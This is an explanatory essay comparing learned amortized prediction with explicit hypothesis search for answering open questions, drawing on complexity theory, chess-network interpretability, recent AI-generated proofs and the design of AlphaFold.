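# Whether answering open scientific and mathematical questions requires explicit hypothesis search

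## What separates learned prediction from explicit search?

An AI system can answer a hard question by prediction or by search. In prediction, a neural network answers the question using patterns it learned from earlier examples. In search, the system generates candidate answers, tests them, discards most of them and uses the results to choose what to try next. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for working out the shapes of proteins, uses prediction. FunSearch uses search to look for mathematical constructions by writing and scoring programs, and AlphaProof uses search to look for formal proofs.

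The difference between learned prediction and explicit search matters mainly for open questions, where nobody can compare the answer with a known one. The only evidence for a prediction is then the system's past record on questions people had already settled. A search supplies its own evidence, a test that the answer passed, but only if such a test exists and the search finds the right candidate before it runs out of computing time. The difference also matters for plans to build AI systems that answer questions without pursuing goals, because a search chooses its steps for their results, which at first sight resembles pursuing a goal.

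The technical name for the predicting side is amortized prediction. To amortize a cost is to spread it out, and Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives the idea an exact form. Take a family of problems, each with its own context $x$ (one protein, one chess position) and an objective $f(y; x)$ that scores every possible answer $y$, lower being better. The solution is

$$y^*(x) \in \arg\min_y f(y; x).$$

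A classical solver starts from scratch for each $x$, trying values of $y$ and evaluating $f$. An amortized model learns the map from $x$ to $y^*$ across many contexts, so most of the computation happens during training and each new answer takes little. In one of Amos's examples, a trained network solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it runs without access to $f$, and semi-amortized if it uses $f$, typically in repeated steps.

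Explicit hypothesis search needs a source of candidates and an evaluator to test them, such as a proof checker, a scoring program, a critic model, or a laboratory experiment. Some evaluators are much more trustworthy than others. Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, is among the strictest. A critic model is a trained network and can be wrong.

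### A small example

Which of 3, 9, 14, 20 and 27 add up to 43?

A direct guess might be 3, 14 and 27, which looks about right but adds up to 44. A system that only predicts would return this wrong answer without checking it. The evaluator, which here just adds the three numbers, exposes the mistake.

The opposite approach, which needs no insight, is to have a program add up every subset in turn. Each number is either in or out, so there are $2^5 = 32$ subsets, counting the empty one. If the program counts through them in binary, with 3 as the lowest digit, it reaches 9 + 14 + 20 = 43 on the fifteenth try. Checking the remaining seventeen shows that there is no second solution, which a guess could not establish. With fifty numbers, however, the same program would have about $10^{15}$ subsets to check.

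A solver can also use guesses to order the checks. The five numbers average 14.6, so 43 probably takes three of them, and there are only ten ways to choose three. Since 43 is odd, the subset must contain an odd number of odd members, which leaves four candidates: 3 + 14 + 20, 9 + 14 + 20, 27 + 14 + 20 and 3 + 9 + 27. The second one works. The guess about size is part of a prior, the probability a model gives to each candidate before it has tested any. If the guess is wrong, the solver moves on to pairs and fours. The rule about odd numbers is certain, so using it to choose candidates saves tests without ruling out any solutions. An even better approach is to notice that all five numbers add up to 73, so the ones left out must make 30, and 27 + 3 is easy to spot. This takes almost no search, but the solver has to think of looking at the numbers left out.

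A better prior reduces the number of samples a search needs by making each one more likely to be right. If each sampled answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the rest, at least one of $k$ samples is right with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, that is 65%. Researchers report this kind of result as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. A high pass@k means only that the samples usually include a correct answer, and an evaluator is still needed to pick it out.

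### From a single pass to a laboratory

Real systems fall along a range. *Going in circles is the way forward* (2020), a paper on vision in brains and machines, treats amortized and iterative inference as a continuum, with a single pass from input to output at one extreme. In a neural network, this is called a forward pass, and it takes a fixed number of computing steps.

Language models can answer some questions with little more than learned prediction. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff tested 14 models without letting them write any reasoning before answering. GPT-5.5, the newest, succeeded about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. The length of question that models can answer at that rate has doubled about once a year since 2019. The researchers attribute most of the gains since GPT-4 to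 chain of thought, the text a language model writes for itself while working towards an answer.

Chain of thought is the simplest way to use test-time compute, which is computation applied to a question after ordinary training is finished. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a single chain is fragile because every later step builds on an early mistake. That is true of a chain that never revises its earlier steps, but *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) lists work that trains models to correct themselves. A chain from such a model can contain its own search, in which the model checks an attempt, finds that it failed, and tries another.

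Parallel sampling draws many complete answers and keeps one, chosen by majority vote or with a verifier. Tree search scores unfinished lines of reasoning and extends the promising ones. *Adaptive Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search for Efficient Test-time Compute Scaling* (2026) describes a version that gets these scores from a process reward model, a network that rates how valid each step is. Evolutionary methods keep several good candidates and generate new ones from them. According to *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), some of these methods compare candidates in pairs instead of using an outside verifier.

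All of these except the single chain need a scaffold, the software that runs a model repeatedly, stores results and controls what it does next. A scaffold can also run teams of agents. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a fixed model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, from chip-level code to formal proofs, with a verifier scoring every attempt. On 10 of the 12 tasks, parallel teams of ten beat agents working independently. They also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers ran one. So the organisation of a search matters as well as its size. At the far end of the range, the evaluator is a laboratory, and a single test may take weeks.

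### Where the search can be

A model that makes predictions without searching can still depend on earlier search by another program. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to play chess with no explicit search during play. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It had learned from 15.3 billion move evaluations by Stockfish 16, a chess engine that does search, and producing those evaluations took the equivalent of about 8,864 days of computing.

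There are at least six places to look for it:

- In training. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, programs that learn chess by playing themselves, use tree search to produce the games that their networks learn from.
- In the data. Stockfish's evaluations are one case. A published proof is another, since it often leaves out the attempts that failed.
- Inside the network, as implicit search: a comparison of alternatives within the activations, with no candidates written out.
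- In the written reasoning, when a model tries an idea and drops it.
- In the scaffold, which may sample, branch or breed candidates.
- In the world, where people or machines run experiments.

Implicit search is the hardest to establish, and the best evidence for it comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela's move-choosing network, without its tree search, on 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker version does not. They replaced the activations on one square at a time with activations from a slightly altered board. Replacing those on the destination square of the *third* move in the best line cut the odds of the correct *first* move enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. A simple probe could also predict that third move from the activations with 92% accuracy.

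Looking ahead along one line of play is different from comparing several. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that a network considers more than one line and has information about positions up to seven moves ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares the internal features behind a network's two favourite moves and reports an overlap of only about 7%, which could mean that the network works out each move separately. The low overlap is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the network is designed to compute each move's score from that move's own start and end squares. The same paper describes a position in which the network gave 35.8% to a pawn capture and only 28.8% to a move that delivers immediate checkmate. A program that checked every legal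 move for mate would have found the checkmate.

For open questions, "without search" is most useful in a narrow sense, meaning that the system tries and tests no candidates after receiving the question. This definition counts scaffolds, experiments, and trial and error in written reasoning as search, but excludes search in the training or the data and anything that happens inside a forward pass. By this standard, the chess player that Ruoss and colleagues built is borderline. It runs its network once for every legal move, about thirty in a typical position, and plays the move with the highest score. They do not call that explicit search, but strictly it is a search one move deep with a learned evaluator.

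Their tournament figures include a cleaner comparison, between the same engine with and without tree search. Leela's move-choosing network alone rated 2292, and the full engine with 400 simulations rated 2858. AlphaZero rated 1777 without search and 2470 with it. Under the usual rating formula, Leela's gap means the version with search takes about 96% of the points against the version without it.

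### New instances and new kinds of question

Most positions in a chess game are new, so memory alone cannot explain how the networks play. But each position is a new instance of a familiar kind of problem and resembles many solved cases. The same is true of one more protein. A new kind of question has no solved cases to learn from, so nobody can do the search in advance. In Amos's notation, a new instance is a fresh $x$ from the training distribution, while a new kind of question has an unfamiliar $f$ or an $x$ from a different distribution.

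The boundary between learned prediction and explicit search is gradual, and prediction can still be useful once search is needed. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) describes a network that takes an image of a fractal and predicts the few geometric rules that generate it. The network does best when test images share the structure of its training images. On an outside benchmark that broke several of the training assumptions at once, its predictions were still good starting points. Refining them matched the average accuracy of a leading image-by-image optimizer, with fewer failures, though the optimizer fitted most individual images more closely. For images unlike the training data, the prediction thus becomes the first candidate in a search. It is not obvious how far this carries over from fractals to fields such as number theory.

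An open question may still be of a familiar kind. A conjecture may be open only because few people have worked on it, and its proof may follow the same pattern as hundreds of earlier proofs.

### An older dispute

People argued about guessing and testing long before neural networks existed. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses*, a 1901 text reposted on a blog in 2013, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued that disproving one hypothesis can take able people their whole working lives and that the possible hypotheses may be infinite in number, so inquiry is hopeless unless the mind has some power to guess right within a few tries. Elsewhere, in passages collected in Mohammadian's *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, Peirce put the possible hypotheses at "trillions of trillions" and the guesses a physicist needs at a dozen or so, but he judged the instinct "not strong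 enough to be oftener right than wrong", so guesses still have to be tested. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré was more interested in where the guesses come from. In an essay reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Henri Poincaré*, he recalls that a key idea about a class of functions came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, after weeks of deliberate work. He thought that perhaps the unconscious mind forms only the promising combinations, which we would now call amortized prediction, or perhaps it forms a great many and a sense of beauty selects a few, which we would now call implicit search. Poincaré leaned towards the second explanation but admitted that it was very hypothetical. He was more confident that mathematicians have to verify their ideas afterwards, because an idea that feels certain is sometimes wrong.

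Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, argued in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976) that intelligent systems solve problems by search. Stating a problem, they held, means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates. But they denied that more search means more intelligence. Chess grandmasters seldom examine more than a hundred branches, while programs of the time might examine a million. Newell and Simon attributed the difference to knowledge, including about 50,000 stored patterns that a master can recognise on the board. On this view, recognition can replace search wherever the patterns fit the problem. A system that knows enough goes straight to its goal, but one that strays into "terra incognita" must search a great deal before it finds its way again.

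## Does theory show that some questions cannot be answered without search?

Newell and Simon's exchange of recognition for search has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a solver's prior gives the right candidate probability $p$. The solver draws candidates from the prior one at a time, each draw independent of the others, and tests them until one passes. The chance of succeeding on exactly the $n$th try is $(1-p)^{n-1}p$, so the average number of tries is

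$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-p)^{n-1}p = \frac{1}{p}.$$

Each try costs one proposal and one test.

A solver facing $2^{20}$ equally likely candidates is missing 20 bits of information and needs about a million tries on average. If a prior supplies 14 of those bits, six are still missing and the average falls to 64 tries. A network that supplies this prior would use about one-sixteenth as much compute overall as blind guessing, even if each try took a thousand times as much. This model has no sharp line between questions that need search and questions that don't. Direct prediction is the case where $p$, the chance that a single try succeeds, is close to 1, and each further missing bit doubles the expected number of tries.

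Real searches can be much easier than this if parts of an answer can be tested separately. Suppose the 20 bits consist of four choices of five bits each, and a test can confirm each choice on its own. The solver then needs only about 4 × 32 = 128 tries. Proof checkers seldom provide such tests. Lean can confirm that a step is valid, but a valid step may not help complete the proof.

Searches can also be harder than the model suggests, because evaluators make mistakes. If an evaluator passes every right candidate but also a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, the first candidate to pass is right with probability

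$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}.$$

With $f$ = 1%, this is about 61% for six missing bits and about 0.01% for 20. A critic model that is good at choosing among a few dozen candidates is therefore close to useless for choosing among a million.

The tries may not be independent either, and a model's average success rate may not show this. If a model has $p = 0.1$ on half of a set of questions and $p = 0$ on the rest, its average success rate is 5%, which suggests twenty tries per question. But the model needs ten tries on average for each question in the first half, and it never answers the others.

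### Gowers's hints

In May 2026, after an OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about distances between points, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggested a way to apply this sort of accounting to proofs. His suggestion appears in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026). The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Gowers calls his version "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". Roughly, it measures a proof's difficulty by the length of the shortest string of bits that would give experts enough hints to reconstruct the proof.

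As he points out, an expert can always do without a hint of $k$ bits by trying all $2^k$ possible strings. So he changes the measure to something like

$$2^k + t,$$

where $t$ is the time the expert needs to finish the proof with the hint in hand. To give hints a length, he imagines a "hint book" that translates bit strings into advice, with the shortest codes for the advice that is most often useful. "Look for a counterexample" might cost a single bit, since the main alternative is to look for a proof.

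A hint to try to disprove a conjecture can be worth more than one bit. Gowers had thought a little about the distance problem, and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove the conjecture. He therefore wants the measure to reflect how surprising a hint is. If an expert gave a counterexample a one-in-sixteen chance, for example, the hint would count as four bits. With that correction, the hint book is a prior over mathematical moves, and $2^k$ is the $1/p$ of the simple model.

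The plus sign in the formula is right if the expert can dismiss a wrong hint almost at once. Suppose the hint is ten bits long and the proof takes eight hours to complete. At one minute per wrong hint, trying all 1,024 strings and then finishing the proof takes about 25 hours. If each wrong hint takes the full eight hours to rule out, the total is 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work. Gowers acknowledges that his formula leaves out the time spent exploring hints and thinks it could be adjusted.

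Gowers does not calculate the complexity of any whole proof, which would be hard because the answer depends on which expert is reading and how motivated they are. But his measure raises a question that researchers could in principle investigate, namely whether AI systems explore the space of hints less efficiently than people. He saw no obvious sign of this in the OpenAI model's chain of thought, but added that each written step might have involved a lot of further thinking, in which case the written record would leave out some of the search.

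### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin described a method in 1973 that needs no experts at all. Run every possible program at the same time, give a program of length $\ell$ bits a share $2^{-\ell}$ of the computing time, and test whatever each program prints. If some program of length $\ell$ finds a correct answer in time $t$, including the time for the test, then the whole procedure finds one in time of about

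$$2^{\ell}\, t.$$

Levin's blind search is optimal in the sense that any other method is a program of some fixed length, and so can be faster by at most a constant factor, however large the problems become.

The problem with Levin's procedure is its constant factor, which is about $10^{30}$ for a method that takes 100 bits to write down. Levin's formula has a product where Gowers's has a sum, because Levin's procedure has no way to detect hopeless programs and has to keep running them. It also uses a very crude prior that favors short programs. Training can do much better by making useful methods quick to find, even those that would take a long program to describe.

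Propositional proofs, which concern formulas built from "and", "or" and "not", have a more exact theory. Krajíček, in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, notes that every fixed proof system has a search algorithm with the best possible running time, though even that algorithm can be extremely slow. A single algorithm can be best across all proof systems if and only if some proof system can efficiently simulate all the others. Krajíček also defines a measure, based on information content, of the search time that individual formulas require. This measure is similar to Gowers's hints but does not involve experts.

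### Finding a proof and checking one

In a 1956 letter, the logician Kurt Gödel asked John von Neumann how many steps a machine would need to find a proof of length $n$. If it needed only about $n$ or $n^2$ steps, Gödel wrote, the machine could take over mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions. The Chinese outlet 新智元 retells the story in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), an article on recent AI proofs.

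Complexity theorists now ask whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this statement have a formal proof of at most $n$ symbols?" belongs to NP, because checking a proof is quick. It is also NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly translate every problem in NP into it. A fast way to find short proofs would therefore be a fast way to solve many other problems, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. This example comes from Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026).

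If P equals NP, an efficient algorithm can find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long, as Fortnow explains in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Levin's search, an algorithm we already have, would then find these proofs in polynomial time, though the constant factor might be too large for it to be useful.

Whether P = NP is still an open question, and most specialists expect that P ≠ NP. Fortnow repeated on 3 December 2026 that he believes this and does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". Aaronson, another complexity theorist, puts his confidence at 96% in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

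He had raised it from 95% because of a proof that Anthropic released on 23 November, followed by one from OpenAI later the same day. Both companies proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. The determinant is a sum of products with alternating signs, and the permanent is the same sum with every sign positive. There is a shortcut for calculating the determinant, but Anthropic's proof shows that calculating the permanent of an $n \times n$ table using only additions and multiplications takes at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ of them, which grows faster than any polynomial (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). The result does not apply directly to neural networks, which also compare and threshold numbers, but it confirms that a problem can lack the shortcut that a nearly identical problem has.

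### What P versus NP would mean for a network

A fixed network that reads inputs of any length and runs for polynomial time is a polynomial-time algorithm, whatever its weights are. So if P ≠ NP, every such network fails on some instances of every NP-complete problem.

This does not rule out training a separate, larger network for each input size and using any amount of computation to train it. The class P/poly covers this case. It contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve, with a different circuit for each input length and no limit on the computation used to find it. If NP is not contained in P/poly, no family of polynomial-size networks answers all instances in a single forward pass, however the networks are trained.

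That assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP, so it is also unproved. The main reason to believe it is a 1980 theorem by Richard Karp and Richard Lipton. They showed that if NP were inside P/poly, a hierarchy of apparently increasingly hard classes would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists think likely.

These results apply to search as well. If P ≠ NP, a search that stops after polynomial time also fails on some instances. Unlike a forward pass, a search can keep running. So the theory implies that some instances take a very long computation, but it leaves open whether that computation has to consist of trying candidates.

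### The exponential time hypothesis

Until October 2026, there was a popular argument that theory more or less showed that some questions cannot be answered without search. In 3-SAT, the standard NP-complete problem, one has to set $n$ true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. There are $2^n$ possible settings. The exponential time hypothesis was the conjecture that exponential growth is unavoidable, meaning that for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$.

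The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives OpenAI's running time, for $n$ variables and $m$ conditions, as

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

This running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it is compatible with P ≠ NP, but it eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every positive $c$. The algorithm even counts all the solutions in that time, so it cannot be going through the settings one by one.

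This result is not useful in practice. Szeider calculated from OpenAI's parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version of the algorithm that attains the stated bound does an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and conditions. The observable universe has about $2^{266}$ atoms. These figures are for OpenAI's algorithm, and there are simpler ones, including one that Cook (2026) reported a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Even so, Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind many practical 3-SAT programs. That method is a search in the full sense, because it guesses values until it reaches a contradiction, identifies which guesses caused it, and adds a condition that prevents it from repeating them.

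The refutation removes an argument that exhaustive search is necessary, but it does not provide a practical alternative. It also removes the support for lower bounds that assume the exponential time hypothesis.

### Needing more steps is different from needing alternatives

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, in one pass, a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in the class TC0, provided the number of bits in its internal numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. TC0 consists of problems that can be solved by circuits whose depth stays constant and whose size grows at most polynomially as the input gets longer, using gates that switch on when enough of their inputs are on. It includes multiplying long numbers and sorting a list.

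Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a somewhat idealised transformer can solve exactly the problems in P if it can write a chain of thought with a polynomial number of steps and read it back. If TC0 is smaller than P, as complexity theorists generally expect, there are questions that a model can answer by writing out its work but not in one pass, however well it is trained.

This does not prove that reasoning models need search, though people sometimes cite it as proof. To find where five cups end up after a long list of instructions for rearranging them, one carries out the instructions in order, with nothing to guess or reject. Yet tracking the cups through an arbitrarily long list is beyond TC0 on standard assumptions, so a transformer of fixed depth fails once the list is long enough. It lacks serial computation, meaning steps that depend on the results of earlier steps.

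A chain of thought can supply those steps without comparing any hypotheses. If a problem requires exhaustive search, a chain of polynomial length cannot complete it, because such chains can solve only problems in P. So when a model does better by writing out its reasoning, we can't determine from better performance alone whether the writing contains a search. We have to check whether the model tries ideas and drops them.

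These theorems concern what happens as inputs grow without limit. A real network has about a hundred layers and handles lists correctly up to some length, which the theorems don't give.

### Would an approximate answer be easier?

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, implies that for many optimization problems, accepting a good answer instead of the best one makes a predictor's task easier only up to a point. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, along with a version in Lean.

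A unique game has many variables, each taking one of $k$ values, and rules that link them in pairs. Each rule matches the values of its two variables one-to-one, so choosing a value for one leaves only one acceptable value for the other. If all the rules can be satisfied together, a solution is easy to find. An algorithm can choose a value for one variable, follow the rules to all the variables connected to it, and start again with another value if it reaches a contradiction. This takes at most $k$ attempts for each connected group.

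The difficulty starts when a few rules have to fail, because the chain of deductions is no longer reliable. The theorem is that for any small positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a $k$ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules can be satisfied from games where at most a share $\delta$ can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP. For example, it can be NP-hard to distinguish games where 99% of the rules can be satisfied from games where at most 1% can.

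*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson 2026) explains that the theorem also makes it NP-hard, for a whole range of optimization problems, to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming, a standard technique. One of these problems is Max Cut, which asks how to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A known algorithm guarantees about 87.8% of the best possible number without trying out divisions one after another, but guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard. Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI also proved the hardness result for Max Cut directly, without relying on unique games.

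If NP is not contained in P/poly, no polynomial-size network can guarantee 88% on every graph in one pass. Such a network may still achieve 99% on most of the graphs it is given. The theorem is also of little use where approximation makes no sense, as with proofs, which must be entirely correct.

### Worst cases and the questions people ask

Every hardness result so far is about the worst instances of an infinite family of questions. No result about NP or TC0 can show that one particular question requires search. If a theorem has a proof, some network prints that proof when asked, if only because its weights happen to store it.

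The worst case may also be rare. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that current tools solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems, so a proof of NP-completeness is now a reason to try other approaches. Fortnow also accepts that P ≠ NP could be true even if solvers and neural networks work well on all the problems we care about. In November 2026 he wrote that we were running out of real-world problems that still needed P = NP, apart from breaking codes.

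Codes are an exception because they are hard to break in typical cases, not only in the worst ones. They also show that having solved examples doesn't guarantee that a network can learn to predict the answers to new problems. Multiplying two random 1,000-digit primes creates a problem, factoring the product, whose answer is already known. A computer can generate as many of these solved problems as anyone wants, but if factoring is as hard as cryptographers assume, no amount of training on them will produce a network of practical size that can factor new products.

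Open questions in mathematics may be more like the practical instances than like codes, because cryptographers choose problems to have no usable pattern and nobody chose the problems of number theory that way. In *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, Azerbayev (2022) considers whether the space of proofs that people can find is simple enough for a program to navigate without any learning. He doubts it, since even Go seems to require methods that nobody can write down explicitly, but he does not rule it out. Experts' intuitions have already failed on famous open problems, so $p$ must be small for experts, though it need not be small for a system with different training. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, notes that OpenAI's system solved under 10% of the problems it received, so much difficulty remains, although a failure does not show that more search would have worked.

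The size of a search also depends on what one decides to search over. Gasarch (2026) describes an example in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, the problem of finding how many colours the plane needs if no two points exactly one unit apart may have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are too few by constructing a network of 1,581 points that four colours cannot cover. OpenAI later ruled out five by showing that any valid colouring with five colours would yield another one with a certain regularity, and that no colouring of that kind exists. When Gasarch heard of the result, he assumed OpenAI had searched cleverly for a larger network, but the proof doesn't use one. An estimate of the difficulty based on the number of possible networks would therefore not have applied to this proof. The finished proof doesn't show how many other approaches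 the system tried first, though.

### Why a new kind of question is different

Learning theory gives a rough idea of how many solved cases amortized prediction needs. Suppose training selects one rule from $2^b$ possible rules. If the selected rule gets all $N$ solved cases right, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ it is wrong on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of new cases, as long as

$$N \ge \frac{b \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

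With $b = 1{,}000$ and both $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 1%, this comes to about 70,000 solved cases. The bound is pessimistic, and large networks often learn from fewer examples than such formulas require. But it assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the solved ones, and that assumption is hard to avoid. For a new kind of question, there are no solved cases ($N = 0$), so the formula gives no guarantee.

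The "no free lunch" theorems of learning theory show that if every possible pattern is equally likely, no learner predicts unseen cases better than chance. The real world does not meet that condition, since people do learn from experience. Different kinds of questions have things in common, and Gowers's hint book suggests where to look for them. For example, "look for a counterexample" is useful advice in both geometry and number theory. A network that has never seen a solved example of a new kind of question may still have learned which moves tend to work, and that can supply many of the missing bits. In that case, the network has amortized the choice of moves. It has to find any bits it still lacks by trying things, and each missing bit doubles the number of tries needed.

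Nobody can know $p$ in advance for a question of this sort, because measuring it requires solved cases. Where a strict test exists, as it does for proofs, a system can manage without knowing $p$ by guessing and checking. If its first guess passes, it has answered a new question with no search beyond a single test. Without a test, the system cannot tell a correct first guess from a wrong one, and if the existing data fit several answers equally well, more computation of either kind will not show which is correct.

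## How does AlphaFold predict a structure without searching for it?

AlphaFold is the best-known system that answers open scientific questions by learned prediction. Given a protein's sequence of amino acids, it predicts the three-dimensional shape the protein folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. Experimenters can measure the shape directly, but this takes months or years per protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that they had done this for around 100,000 different proteins, while biologists knew the sequences of billions.

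In principle, the sequence is all one needs. A protein chain generally settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, and the laws of physics fix the energy of every shape. In Amos's notation, the context $x$ is the sequence, $y$ is a shape and $f$ is its energy. The trouble is the number of shapes. A chain of 100 amino acids has 99 links, each with two angles that can turn. If every angle had just three stable settings, the number of possible shapes would be

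$$3^{198} \approx 3 \times 10^{94}.$$

Testing every possible conformation of a protein could take a computer more than $10^{63}$ times the age of the universe, even at ten trillion conformations per second. The molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal, who drew attention to the problem in 1969, put the number of conformations at $10^{300}$ in one estimate. Yet many proteins fold in less than a second.

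This is Levinthal's paradox, and the usual explanation is that a folding chain does not try shapes at random. Its energy falls as parts of the chain reach good positions, which provides feedback along the way. If each of the 198 angles could be tested separately by its effect on the energy, with three settings per angle, 198 × 3 = 594 tests would be enough. Real proteins are harder because the best setting for one angle depends on amino acids that may be far away along the chain.

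Picking one shape out of $3^{198}$ takes about 314 bits of information. The count is crude, but it means a system that predicts the right shape on its first try must get nearly all of those bits from something other than testing shapes.

### Searching for low energy

Until recently, computational biologists relied almost entirely on physical models, according to *Deep learning and protein structure modeling* (Baek and Baker, 2022). Such a model estimates the energy of a protein shape by adding up terms for the interactions between atoms. A program like Rosetta, which has a hand-designed energy function, searches for shapes with low energy. It can do this by fragment assembly, building a structure from short pieces of known ones and repeatedly swapping pieces. That can take hours or days for a single protein, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*. Gradient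 descent, which repeatedly adjusts the shape in the direction that lowers its energy, is much faster, but it can end in a local minimum, a shape that has lower energy than similar shapes but is still wrong.

*Starting at Go* recounts that by around 2010, researchers had begun using evolutionary evidence to predict protein structures. Suppose a large amino acid at position 20 fits against a small one at position 75. If a mutation replaces the large one with a smaller one, a later mutation that puts a larger one at position 75 can fill the gap. Across thousands of related proteins from different species, the two positions will tend to change together, which suggests that they touch. A single contact between distant parts of the chain rules out an enormous number of shapes, and researchers can find it without calculating energies.

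The first AlphaFold combined this evidence with a search. Senior, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning*, present it as a way to learn the energy function. A network with 220 blocks predicted the distance between every pair of residues (the amino acids in a chain). The program turned these predictions into a potential, a score that is lowest when a shape's distances match the predicted ones. According to *Deep Learning in Proteomics*, the total score also included predicted backbone angles and terms from Rosetta that prevent atoms from overlapping. The program then adjusted the shape's backbone angles step by step to lower this total.

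DeepMind tested AlphaFold in 2018 at CASP, a blind contest held every two years on structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. In *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, Senior, Evans and colleagues describe the three versions it used. Two built structures from fragments, and the third used simple gradient descent, which did about as well and ran faster. The learned potential was smooth enough that following it downhill usually led to a good structure. AlphaFold's summed score in the harder categories was 68.3, against 48.2 for the runner-up, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*.

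The network predicted an objective in one pass, and an ordinary optimizer then searched for a structure using that objective. Amos would call this semi-amortized. Most of the difficulty was in predicting an objective smooth enough for the optimizer, which would have failed on a rougher one.

### What AlphaFold 2 does with a sequence

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in the 2020 contest, uses a network that outputs the positions of all the atoms except hydrogen. It has no separate optimizer for finding the shape.

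Before the network runs, standard programs search databases for relatives of the protein, including one database of 2.2 billion sequences that the team built. They line up the relatives in a table, called a multiple sequence alignment, with one row for each protein and one column for each position. The system can also use up to four relatives with known structures as templates. This step searches existing data for evidence and doesn't propose possible shapes for the protein.

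The next stage, the Evoformer, is a stack of 48 network blocks that works on two tables at once, the alignment and a table with an entry for every pair of residues. Each block uses alignment columns that vary together to update the pair entries, and uses the pair entries to guide how it processes the alignment. It also updates each pair's entry using the entries that link both residues to a third. If residue A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B, and B is 5 from C, then A and C cannot be more than 10 apart. The layout of the network makes this rule easy to learn but does not enforce it.

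The structure module turns the pair table into a shape. It treats every residue as a separate rigid piece and starts with all of them at the same point, facing the same way. It then moves and turns all the pieces at once, in a fixed series of steps. The links between neighbouring residues can break during these steps, which would be unphysical in a simulation. Allowing these breaks avoids a serious difficulty that programs face when they search over angles, because turning one angle in the middle of a connected chain swings everything after it.

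The system then feeds its output back into the same network and runs it again, which Jumper and colleagues call recycling. With three more passes after the first, the signal goes through 192 Evoformer blocks. Small additional networks predict how accurate the result is, giving a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each residue and another score for the whole structure. The system runs five trained versions of the network and keeps the structure with the highest confidence.

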